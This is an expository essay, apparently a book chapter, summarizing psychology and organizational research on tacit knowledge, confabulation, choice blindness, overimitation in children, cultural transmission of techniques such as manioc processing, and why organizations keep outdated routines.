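Perhaps the students had no rule to report. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* describes a proposal that people remember particular situations and what they did in them, and repeat whatever worked. This resembles Logan's theory that practice replaces calculation with memory. A manager who works this way has nothing in her head that corresponds to the equation, so "I don't know" is an accurate answer when someone asks her for the rule. She might find it much easier to say what she did the last time output fell to 6,000 tons.

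### What counts as being unable to say?

Psychologists who doubt that people learn unconsciously have criticized the use of verbal reports to test awareness. In *Implicit learning*, Dienes and Berry (1997) describe two requirements that David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed for such tests. A test must cover the knowledge that produces the performance, and it must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant knowledge the person is conscious of. Asking people to explain how they do something is a poor test by this standard, because they may leave out whatever they are unsure of.

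In experiments with artificial grammars, how much people can report of what they know depends on how they are asked. People memorize strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. In one experiment that Dienes and Berry describe, people judged 63% of strings correctly, but applying the rules they wrote down afterwards would have given only 53% correct, barely better than guessing. In another, people marked the part of each string that they thought made it right or wrong, and these marks accounted for all of their accuracy.

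Ben Newell and David Shanks extended the criticism to decision making in a 2014 review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. They argued that tests of awareness should be reliable and sensitive, ask about information relevant to the decision, and come as soon as possible after the decision. By these standards, they found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences.

Dienes and Berry think that knowledge can be unconscious in another sense. A person may keep choosing correctly while believing that she is guessing. A sensitive test would detect her knowledge, but she is unlikely to pass it on to a trainee because she doesn't know she has it. Both sides could be right about an expert who leaves something out of her ordinary explanation. The critics have good grounds for doubting that she *cannot* state it, but a colleague who relies on that explanation still won't hear it.

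Experts can also explain a skill well in general but remember little about how they just used it. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001), in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance*, asked skilled golfers and novices to describe how to putt and to recall a putt they had just taken. The golfers gave fuller general descriptions but remembered less about their own putts. When they had to use an oddly shaped putter, which made them pay attention to their movements, they remembered more. Proceduralization could explain why they normally remember so little. The risk is that a golfer who can't remember why she just aimed left may give her general account of putting instead.

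### A skill in one minute

People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex are a favourite example of tacit knowledge. The visible difference is in a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. Professionals can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, but according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 pictures and asked him to circle the important part of each. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the male bumps bulged and the female ones were flat or concave. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that this was the difference.

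They then wrote an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Novices who read it improved from 60.5% to 84% correct on the 18 pictures, while novices who took the test twice without it went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals scored 72%. The instruction also made novices more likely to fail on the same pictures as the professionals, raising the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture from 0.21 to 0.82.

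This doesn't mean that a minute of reading can replace years of work. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals remembered seeing pictures like these. With a live chick, unlike a picture, they can press on the bump to see its shape more clearly. The researchers also worked out their rule from the 18 test pictures, so it might work less well on others.

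Still, the rule was much easier to state than the professionals' failure to state it suggested. Some of them had even described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Carlson could point to the right places to look, and two outsiders could see what those places had in common. The professionals may not have been using this rule themselves, though. They also talked about matching each chick to one of many remembered types, with estimates of the number of types ranging from 45 for each sex to over a thousand.

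### Reasons that were not the cause

False reasons are harder to detect than missing ones, because a listener who hears an answer has no cause to keep asking. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best and why. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

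Confabulation is sincerely giving an explanation of one's own behaviour that does not describe its actual cause. Nisbett and Wilson think people produce such explanations as an onlooker would, by asking what could plausibly have caused the behaviour. For example, the knit of a stocking is a plausible reason for preferring it, unlike its place on a table.

They found another example in a 1931 problem-solving experiment. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. After people had been stuck for several minutes, he casually walked past and set one of the cords moving. They typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a different hint, twirling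 a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them said that the useless hint had helped them and the real one had not.

If people explain themselves as an onlooker would, their explanations should be no more accurate than an onlooker's. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a file on a job applicant and varying five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, predicted how such details would affect a rating.

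For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, but the onlookers' predictions did just as well, at 0.98. For the three other ratings, including how much they liked the applicant, the women's reports were almost uncorrelated with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's guess, a standard that could also apply to AI models' reports about themselves. But each correlation covered only five details and used averages across many people, so it can't show whether any one woman knew what had influenced her.

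The stocking study has the same weakness, since some people who chose the right-hand pair would have chosen it wherever it lay. Another of their experiments shows roughly how much this matters. Students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the share who gave the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. About half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have done so anyway, so a student who said she thought of Tide because her mother used it may have been right.

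Nisbett and Wilson admit that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper might accurately describe her experience when she says that one pair felt smoother, but explain her choice badly because she doesn't know that the pair's position made it seem so.

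### Explaining a choice one didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect when individuals give false reasons for their choices. An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, he then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had picked it. For three of those pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

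People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People did no better when the two faces looked less alike, but they noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

Most people explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Some people praised features that only the face they had rejected had. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by mentioning a smile while looking at a solemn woman, so the real choice had left some trace. Many of the reasons were too general to assign to either face.

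According to the BPS, Britain's psychological society, Johansson said that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. But they can't rule out that people half noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps without reporting them. It also lists similar results with sounds, touch, tastes and smells, and with political attitudes.

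The people in this experiment were judging strangers' faces, often within a few seconds, and had nothing at stake. An expert would probably notice if someone swapped her decision for its opposite. The experiment also doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices were false. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility only as a radical reading of their results. But people can give equally good reasons for a choice they never made, so confidence and detail don't prove that an expert's stated reason was the real one.

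### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought psychologists who distrusted people's reports of their own thinking had been asking for the wrong kind. In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), they argued that people can accurately report the thoughts passing through their attention. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say "36 times 4 is 144" as she works it out. Saying it may slow her down, but it should not change how she solves the problem. If a researcher asks her to explain why she is doing it that way, she has to think more, which may change her method or produce a reason that played no part in it. The longer the researcher waits to ask, the more she has to reconstruct.

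On this view, the shoppers' explanations were the kind of report most likely to be wrong, because the researchers asked for causes after the choice was over. Nisbett and Wilson similarly limit their conclusion to questions asked seconds or minutes after a response. They say their studies do not show that people could never report accurately, for example if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

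Thinking aloud captures only what a person attends to, and a compiled procedure may run without producing any thought to report. The chess players who missed the short mate, for instance, did not realize that the familiar solution was still drawing their eyes. A record of someone thinking aloud is therefore better evidence that a reported thought occurred than that an unreported process did not. The surgeons' commentary was only partly thinking aloud, because they were also teaching, which involves choosing what to say and explaining it.

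The golfers' results with the odd putter suggest that experts would report more if they were given an unfamiliar tool or a difficult case, because they would have to pay attention to steps they normally take without thinking. But they might then describe how they cope with the unfamiliar situation, which could differ from their usual method.

### People who knew what mattered to them

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that people can know their own reasons. In three studies with about 300 people each, participants each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with a table comparing the options on nine features. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

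The researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices. A weight is a number for how much a feature counts. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. She would choose a home with the best size and the worst kitchen (a score of 0.75) over one with the worst size and the best kitchen (a score of 0.20). With enough choices, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate her weights.

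The correlation between people's reported and inferred weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Many people had chosen homes by a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had treated all the important ones as equal. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with the roughly 17% expected from guessing.

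Morris and colleagues also applied a stricter form of the onlooker standard than Nisbett and Bellows had. They showed each onlooker all the choices one person had made, and paid the onlookers for accuracy. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate, which makes it less likely that the choosers relied on private knowledge, such as how much they had hated living in a small flat, instead of observing their own thinking.

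These results surprised specialists. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80.

The task made accurate reports easier in some ways. The features were laid out in a table, and people had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told to pay attention to how they chose. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found less self-knowledge among parents choosing between schools. The correlation between how important they said a feature was and its weight in their choices averaged only 0.39. If they had chosen by the weights they stated, 16% of their choices would have differed. These correlations compare parents with one another on each feature, while Morris and colleagues compared features within each person, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.80 does not directly measure how much harder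 the parents' task was.

Morris and colleagues' findings are compatible with the stocking study, because their participants chose by features that anyone would accept as reasons, while the shoppers were influenced by something that hardly anyone would. But the participants' advantage over onlookers is evidence against the claim that people explain themselves only as an onlooker would. We can't learn much about compiled procedures from either study, since a hundred choices is very little practice compared with a surgeon's career.

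### When to trust a report, and what silence means

People's reports of their own actions are most trustworthy when given during the task or straight afterwards, and when they concern something the person was paying attention to. People report what they noticed and did more reliably than what caused them to do it. They can also report accurately how much different considerations mattered, at least when the considerations were explicit and people were paying attention to their choices. Experts' routine decisions often don't meet these conditions, because practice has removed the need for attention.

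Training adds another problem by giving experts ready-made reasons. Nisbett and Wilson point out that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers learn formal rules for weighing evidence, and could probably recite them before assessing any patient or share. A stockbroker who follows the rules will explain her decisions accurately, but one whose practice has drifted from them may give the same explanation. To tell whether the explanation is accurate, researchers have to compare it with her decisions, as Morris and colleagues did.

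A person's failure to give a reason is just as hard to interpret. A reason still affects what she does if changing the relevant fact or goal would change her action, whether or not she can name the reason. Chick sexers may be unable to describe the shape they look for, but if it guides them, changing the shape will change their answer. They also know why hatcheries want the chicks sorted, so a person can be unable to explain how she does something and still know what it is for.

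People can also state a reason that isn't guiding what they do. Watson and colleagues' volunteers knew which fruits to avoid and still sometimes pressed for them. Changing the circumstances is a better way to find out whether a reason still affects someone's behavior than asking them. Suppose a driver always turns left at the church but has forgotten that she did it to avoid the school traffic. If she goes straight on during the school holidays, when the road is clear, the traffic still affects her choice even though she can't say so. If she still turns left during the holidays, she is probably just repeating the turn.

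## Why do people copy actions whose purpose they do not know?

The driver who turns left at the church started doing so to avoid school traffic, even if she has forgotten that. If her son learns the route by watching her, he will turn left there too, but he can't recall the reason because he never knew it. People learn many procedures this way, without learning the reasons for them. Psychologists study this by demonstrating a task that includes some useless steps and recording which steps people copy.

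### A hole that led nowhere

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), a demonstrator retrieved a reward from a plastic box. She first hit and removed a bolt on top of the box, then poked a metal rod into the hole underneath, where a barrier stopped it. These steps did not help her reach the reward. She then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull the reward out. One box was opaque and another was clear, so anyone watching the clear one could see the rod hit the barrier.

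Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland tried both boxes after seeing three demonstrations with each. The table shows the median share of their rod insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Participants | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
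| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque and they couldn't see what the step did, but mostly left it out when the box was clear. Those that started with the clear box seem to have applied what they learned there to the opaque one. The children copied the step with both boxes.

Each row had only six chimpanzees, and poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them, so they may have learned where to poke rather than how. But the contrast with children has held up. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, there is still no evidence that apes copy steps they can see are useless.

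In the main experiment, children copied the experimenter even when she left the room after telling them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward. She left because children in a pilot study had told her that the game was about copying her, so they may have thought they were supposed to.

### A warning that didn't help

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, gave the name "overimitation" to copying visibly unnecessary steps along with the useful ones. They tried hard to stop children from doing it, first by training 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An adult would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then ask whether he had needed the feather. He praised children who said no and corrected those who said yes.

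The adult then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step, and left the room. The children performed that step far more often than others who had the same training but had to open the object without a demonstration. Their odds of doing so were 147 times as high for one object, 22 times for another and 5 times for a third. Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as the rest.

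Next, the adult told each child that the study was over. He pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready for the next participant. For two of the three objects, the children copied the useless step about as often as before. For the third they copied it less, but still much more than children who had never seen the step.

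With another 29 children, the adult warned that he might do something "silly and extra", like the feather, and told them to do only what they had to. The warning made no significant difference, although Luchins's much vaguer one had helped his water-jar students.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as necessary to make it work. When the adult turned part of one object by an awkward handle, 78% of the children who copied this useless step found an easier way to do it, so they weren't simply mimicking movements. Children also copied much less when the useless step involved a second object that didn't touch the one containing the toy, as if they knew the step couldn't have any effect.

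### Why children copy

Mistaken belief is only one of several explanations.

- A child may believe that the useless step helps to get the toy out.
- She may think that the step is part of doing the task properly, just as footballers have to move the ball without using their hands.
- She may want to be like the adult, or to get on with them.
- She may trust the adult's skill. She doesn't know what the step does, but someone competent thinks it worth doing, and copying it costs her little.

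All four explanations predict that children will copy, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. In *Why do children overimitate?*, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) studied how 95 children aged three and five reacted when someone else skipped the useless step. In one game, an adult turned the hand of a clock on a separate box, then released a marble that rolled down and rang a bell. She told some children that she was going to "dax" and others that she was going to ring the bells. After the children had a turn, a puppet played once with the clock step and once without it, and the bell rang both times.

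If a puppet rings the bell without using the clock, a child who believed the clock made it ring should have no complaint. A child who copied to be like the adult also has no obvious reason to care what the puppet does. But a child who thinks the clock is part of the game should object, even though the bell rang.

Children clearly objected on 29% of the turns when the puppet skipped the useless step, and hardly ever when it included the step. Some objected after the bell had rung, especially if the adult had called the game "daxing". The five-year-olds tended to say that the puppet had played incorrectly when it left the step out. When the children had a second turn, all but one still copied the useless step in at least one of their three games.

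This is good evidence that many children see useless steps as rules. But about half of the children never objected. They also copied somewhat less on their second turn, so some may at first have believed that the step worked. The experiment also doesn't rule out that children copy because they trust the adult, since a child might object if she thinks the puppet is ignoring some reason the adult had.

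Other experiments suggest that children copy for different reasons in different situations. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, which used familiar objects, children who copied an unnecessary action later rated it as sillier than children who hadn't copied it, which is hard to explain if they believed it was necessary. Mistaken belief that an action is necessary may matter more when a task is confusing. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes an earlier finding that children copied less when the useless step involved a different tool from the useful one, perhaps because using the same tool for both makes the useless step look useful.

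*The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'* gives some evidence that trust is one reason people copy. Children saw one person use an inefficient method on a box and another use a more efficient one. Six- and seven-year-olds copied the inefficient method more if they had learned that the person using it had been taught, and also if they couldn't see how the box worked. Neither made a difference to four- and five-year-olds.

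Children's wish to bond with others may influence their copying mainly when they know they have a choice of solutions. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind people equally at first, but preferred to copy the kind ones once they knew of more than one solution. A wish to please the experimenter can't be the whole explanation, because *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of copying among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment.

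### Do people everywhere overimitate?

Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, expected children to copy less in communities where adults rarely teach them directly. They compared children in Brisbane with children from San communities in southern Africa, whose recent ancestors were hunter-gatherers. After a demonstration, the San children copied the useless steps on an average of 2.88 boxes out of three, and the Brisbane children on 2.50. The difference was not significant, but each group had only eight children.

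In their second experiment, ten of the 62 San children worked out how to open all three boxes by hand before any demonstration. An adult then showed them a more awkward method that used a tool and included useless steps. All ten switched to the adult's method on every box. They can't have believed the useless steps were necessary, since they had just opened the boxes without them.

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, doubted that the San findings showed a universal human trait, because the San groups had long been in close contact with Western society. They tested two neighbouring peoples in the Central African Republic, the Aka, who hunt and gather, and the Ngandu, who farm. An adult from the child's own community demonstrated four useless and two useful steps on a transparent box. Among the children who got the reward out,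 9 of 15 Aka children left out all the useless steps, compared with 2 of 13 Ngandu children. In earlier British studies, no children of that age had left them all out.

Berl and Hewlett suggest that Aka children may copy less because their society values personal autonomy and treats people of all ages as equals. However, only 11% of the successful Aka adults left out all the useless steps, so those values can't be the whole explanation. The Aka may also give their children objects whose workings are easier to see.

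Studies of overimitation can be compared only roughly. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* that researchers use different tasks, demonstrators and instructions, and often give a child who taps a box once the same score as one who taps it five times. The Aka results are still a good reason not to call overimitation universal among children. People also don't simply grow out of it, since adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

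### A poison that works slowly

Copying steps without understanding them can also protect people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of manioc, a root that feeds many people in the tropics and whose bitter varieties release cyanide. In parts of the Amazon, people scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the starch and fibre from the liquid, and leave them for days before baking. Boiling the roots takes much less work, removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause serious harm over years.

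Suppose a woman tests the longer method by leaving out a step. Her family eats the manioc and feels fine, and she saves hours of work. If someone falls ill years later, she has little reason to suspect the manioc, since people fall ill for many reasons. The better she is at dropping steps that make no visible difference, the more likely she is to poison her family. Henrich argues that people can pass on an effective method for generations without knowing why its steps work.

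*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* objects that such knowledge is fragile. A person who copies a technique may do well until the usual materials run out or she needs the tool for another task. To adapt the technique, she will often need to know why it worked. Because the woman doesn't know what her method is for, she may do hours of unnecessary work if she moves to a place where people grow sweet manioc, which contains much less poison. If she starts growing a more poisonous variety, she won't know that her usual method may not be enough.

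### Better wheels without better theories

People may even improve a technology they don't understand. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* explains that the wheel had four spokes, each with a weight, and that people moved the weights to try to make it travel faster. They worked in chains of five, and each person received the previous person's results.

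The wheels became faster along the chains, but people at the end were no better than people at the start at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. Weights close to the centre made a wheel easier to turn, and the right imbalance gave it a push at the start. People could improve the wheel without knowing either fact, by keeping the fastest version so far, moving a weight and seeing what happened. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* concludes that people can improve a technology in this way as long as they selectively copy successful solutions.

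So understanding isn't always necessary, but it can help. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that in another study with the same set-up, people who understood the technology improved it more. In a basket-making experiment described in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people made and improved baskets without any instruction, which suggests that they could reason about what would work. Makers of traditional tools also have some causal knowledge. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed Hadza bow makers in Tanzania and found that they understood some, but not all, of the mechanics of their bows.

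The wheel was also unusually easy to learn from, because it had only four weights and people saw its speed at once. Nobody could improve manioc processing by comparing the results of two meals. Perhaps people copied families who stayed healthy, or communities with safer methods did better over generations. Either process would preserve useful steps without anyone knowing which ones they were, and could preserve useless steps too.

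### Which steps can a learner safely drop?

A learner who doesn't know what a step is for has to weigh the effort of copying it against the risk of leaving it out. Suppose a step takes one minute, and skipping it has a one in a hundred chance of wasting ten hours of her time. Skipping it saves her one minute but wastes six on average, so she should copy the step even though it is probably useless. Children lose only a few seconds by copying a useless step on a toy box.

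This reasoning could justify almost any ritual if the learner imagines a bad enough disaster, so she needs evidence that the risk is real, such as the skill of the person she is copying or a long record of good results. She can also try leaving the step out, but this is informative only if any harm would show up soon, and wise only if she could undo it. She can run this test on a toy box but not on manioc, where the harm would appear late and could not be undone.

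People don't always drop the steps that turn out to be unnecessary, although one theory of overimitation says that they copy everything first and drop those steps later. The ten San children adopted useless steps after they had managed without them, and most of the children who saw the puppet ring the bell without the clock still copied a useless step afterwards. If the children thought of the step as a rule, seeing that the toy worked without it gave them no reason to stop.

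These learners are in a similar position to a new employee who inherits a routine, or an AI model trained to copy behaviour without the reasons for it. Unlike the manioc eater, the driver's son can experiment safely, by driving straight on past the church one morning when it doesn't matter if he is late. But if he tries this during the school holidays, he will find the road clear and may wrongly conclude that his mother never had a reason to turn.

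## Why do organizations keep routines that no longer serve their purpose?

Like the driver's son, new employees often learn what to do by watching colleagues, who may not know the reasons either. Suppose a bakery's first scale often gave false readings, so the head baker told the staff to weigh every batch twice. The bakery has since bought a reliable scale, but the staff still weigh every batch twice.

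The second weighing is an organizational routine, a regular, shared way of doing something that can outlast any one member of the organization. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term broadly to cover rules, procedures, strategies and technologies. They argue that people in organizations mostly match a procedure to the situation instead of working out the consequences of each choice. Newcomers who learn a routine get "the lessons, but not the history".

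### Where is the reason?

Forms and equipment can preserve a step without preserving the reason for it. The batch form has two boxes for the weight, so a new baker will weigh the dough twice but will find nothing on it about the old scale. The head baker may remember the problem with that scale, or someone may have explained it in a manual. If nobody wrote the reason down, it will be lost when the head baker retires, and the second weighing can continue for as long as the bakery uses the form.

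Levitt and March point out that recording experience costs money, so organizations leave much of it unrecorded. They add that frequent use tends to make a detailed routine easier to recall than the more general one it belongs to. A baker may remember to weigh the dough twice but forget the general practice of double-checking unreliable instruments, and so keep weighing twice even once her scale is reliable.

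The historian Elting Morison told a story about British artillery early in the Second World War. An efficiency expert filmed a gun crew and noticed that two of the men stood to attention for three seconds while the gun fired. He showed the film to an old colonel, who was puzzled at first and then realized that this was when crews used to hold the horses, which trucks had since replaced. Morison heard the story secondhand, so it is an anecdote and not evidence, but it illustrates how the reason for a routine can survive only in the memory of someone who no longer performs it.

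Sometimes an organization never had a good reason of its own for adopting a routine. Levitt and March describe research on civil service reform in American cities, where early adopters tended to be cities that the reform suited, but imitation seems to explain later adoptions better. A firm can also do well for reasons unrelated to its routines, such as a booming economy. Its managers may then credit whatever routines they started with, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning.

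### Two players and six cards

Psychologists can study how a routine forms by having two people learn one from scratch. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan designed a card game to do this, described in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994). It uses the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on a board, two of them face down. The players take turns swapping the card in their hand for one on the board, and try to get the two of hearts into a position called the target. One player, the Colorkeeper, can swap with the card in the target only if it is the same colour as the card in their hand, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if it has the same number. They cannot see each other's cards or speak, and they earn money as a pair.

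Suppose the three of clubs is on the target and the two of clubs lies face up beside it. The Colorkeeper holds the two of hearts, but can't put it on a club. She swaps it for the two of clubs, which leaves the two of hearts face up, and her partner picks it up. She then puts the two of clubs on the target, and he replaces it with the two of hearts.

Cohen and Bacdayan found that pairs of players developed interlocking patterns of moves with the main characteristics of organizational routines. They concluded from the players' behaviour that each person stored their own part in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is relatively automatic and hard to put into words. On this view, a routine is a kind of group memory that no single member holds in full.

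Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who each played 40 games. On the deal just described, five pairs found the four-move solution, while another pair took 20 moves. Egidi argued that players couldn't have memorized whole sequences, because the deals varied too much. Each player seemed to learn a few if-then rules, much like the production rules in ACT-R, and the pair's sequence of moves emerged from both players' rules. The experiment could not show whether players were aware of their rules, so it is unclear how much of the routine they could have explained.

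### Pairs that kept their first strategy

When a club other than the two is on the target, pairs can win in two ways. In the clubs strategy, the Colorkeeper places the two of clubs, and the Numberkeeper then replaces it with the two of hearts. In the hearts strategy, the Numberkeeper places the heart with the same number as the club, and the Colorkeeper then replaces it with the two of hearts.

Massimo Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo (1997) tested whether early experience fixes players' choice between two strategies in a card game. Bonini and Egidi (1999) describe the experiment in *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior*. Thirty pairs practised on 15 deals that favoured the clubs strategy, and another 30 on 15 deals that favoured the hearts strategy. All 60 pairs then played the same 27 deals, over which the two strategies were equally efficient on average. Each group continued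 to use its first strategy more than the other group did.

Only 10 of the 60 pairs used a single strategy throughout the 27 deals, even on deals that it did not suit, yet they were more efficient overall than the pairs that used both strategies. Bonini and Egidi suggest that sticking to one strategy made each player's moves easier to interpret. When the Colorkeeper picks up the face-up card, she may want to use it herself or to leave her own card for her partner. A partner who expects only one strategy knows which she intends. But nobody assigned the pairs to use one strategy or both, so those that used one may simply have been better players.

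A later experiment included deals on which the practised strategy led to a dead end. In one, the target already held a heart, so the Colorkeeper only needed to get the two of hearts from her partner. In 9 of the 23 pairs that had learned the clubs strategy well, she instead picked up the two of clubs, which she couldn't place on a heart, while he held on to the two of hearts and waited. On a similar deal, 10 of the 21 pairs that had learned the hearts strategy made the same kind of mistake. Bonini and Egidi don't compare these pairs with pairs trained on the other strategy, so it is unclear how many of the errors the training caused.

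Players also paid little attention to what their partners needed. On one deal, the Colorkeeper held a card her partner could have used straight away, but she passed it to him in only 2 of 21 pairs. In 17 pairs, both players began by searching for their own cards, and the Colorkeeper buried her partner's card in the process. The share of pairs who searched separately depended heavily on the deal, ranging from 9% to 81% on four others.

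Some of this rigidity is ordinary Einstellung. When Egidi had people play both roles alone, they also kept the strategy they had learned first. *Target-the-Two* (Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni, 2022) reports on a solo version played at an Italian music festival by 480 people, who each played up to 32 deals. The same strategy was best for the first 16 deals, but the best strategy varied in the other 16. Many people kept using the familiar strategy when it was no longer best. Among players who had learned it well, those who explored were slower but needed fewer moves. The other players did better if they stuck to one strategy.

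Working in pairs adds another obstacle, because a player who sees a better strategy can't use it alone. If the Colorkeeper switches and her partner doesn't, both may wait for cards the other is holding. Because the players couldn't discuss a change, as most colleagues can, the game may exaggerate how hard it is for an organization to switch.

### The competency trap

An organization can keep an inferior routine even when everyone understands both options and wants the best result. People get better results from a routine as they practise it, which gives them more reason to keep using it, while a superior routine they haven't practised would perform worse at first. Levitt and March call this a competency trap, and their examples include the standard typewriter keyboard.

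Aircraft factories provide good evidence that organizations improve with practice. In studies that began in the 1930s, the labour cost of building an airframe fell roughly as

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*⁻ᵃ

Here *C*₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, *C*ₙ is the labour cost of the *n*th, and *a* is a constant that measures how fast costs fall. If *a* is 0.32, for example, doubling the number of airframes built reduces the labour cost of the next one by about a fifth. A factory that changes its method may have to start again near the top of this curve.

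Suppose an old routine yields 10 each time an organization uses it. A new one could eventually yield 15, but yields only 7 at first. If managers compare current results, they see 10 against 7 and keep the old routine. They could make the same comparison every year and never switch, because the new routine can't improve unless people practise it.

Now suppose they do switch, and that each use closes a fifth of the gap between the new routine's current yield and 15.

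| Use | Yield of new routine | Total gain or loss compared with old routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 8.6 | −4.4 |
| 3 | 9.9 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 10.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 | 11.7 | −1.9 |
| 6 | 12.4 | +0.5 |

A trial of three uses would mislead the managers, because the new routine is still slightly worse on the third use. They would need to commit to at least four. Even then, the gains from switching don't make up for the early losses until the sixth use, so an organization that expects to close after five would do better to keep the old routine.

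Anything that reduces the output lost during learning also helps. If staff could train beforehand and start at 9 instead of 7, the new routine would overtake the old one on the second use and make up its initial shortfall on the third, not counting the time and effort spent on training. The size of the improvement matters too, since a new routine that yields 11 on its first day has no shortfall to make up.

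The managers don't know in advance that the new routine will reach 15. If it levels off at 9, they will lose about 10 in total over a four-use trial. If it reaches 15 and they have fifty uses ahead of them, they will gain about 210. The trial is therefore worthwhile even if the new routine has only a one in twenty chance of being better. Real results also vary by chance, so four uses may not be enough to show which routine is better.

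Levitt and March say that learning quickly *within* a new routine makes the trap less likely, while learning quickly *which* routine to use makes it more likely. The example helps to explain why. A new routine that improves quickly soon overtakes the old one, but managers who respond promptly to results will drop the new routine after its first bad result. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, describe a broader tendency for organizations to put the short run first, which would make such trials rare.

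### Newspapers on the internet

A firm's strengths can also hold it back. In *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities*, Leonard-Barton (1992) studied twenty projects to develop new products and processes at five firms. She found that the skills, technical systems and management systems a firm relied on also inhibited innovation, and she called their harmful side core rigidities. She emphasized that these strengths are rooted in the firm's values, which may make them harder to give up than equipment.

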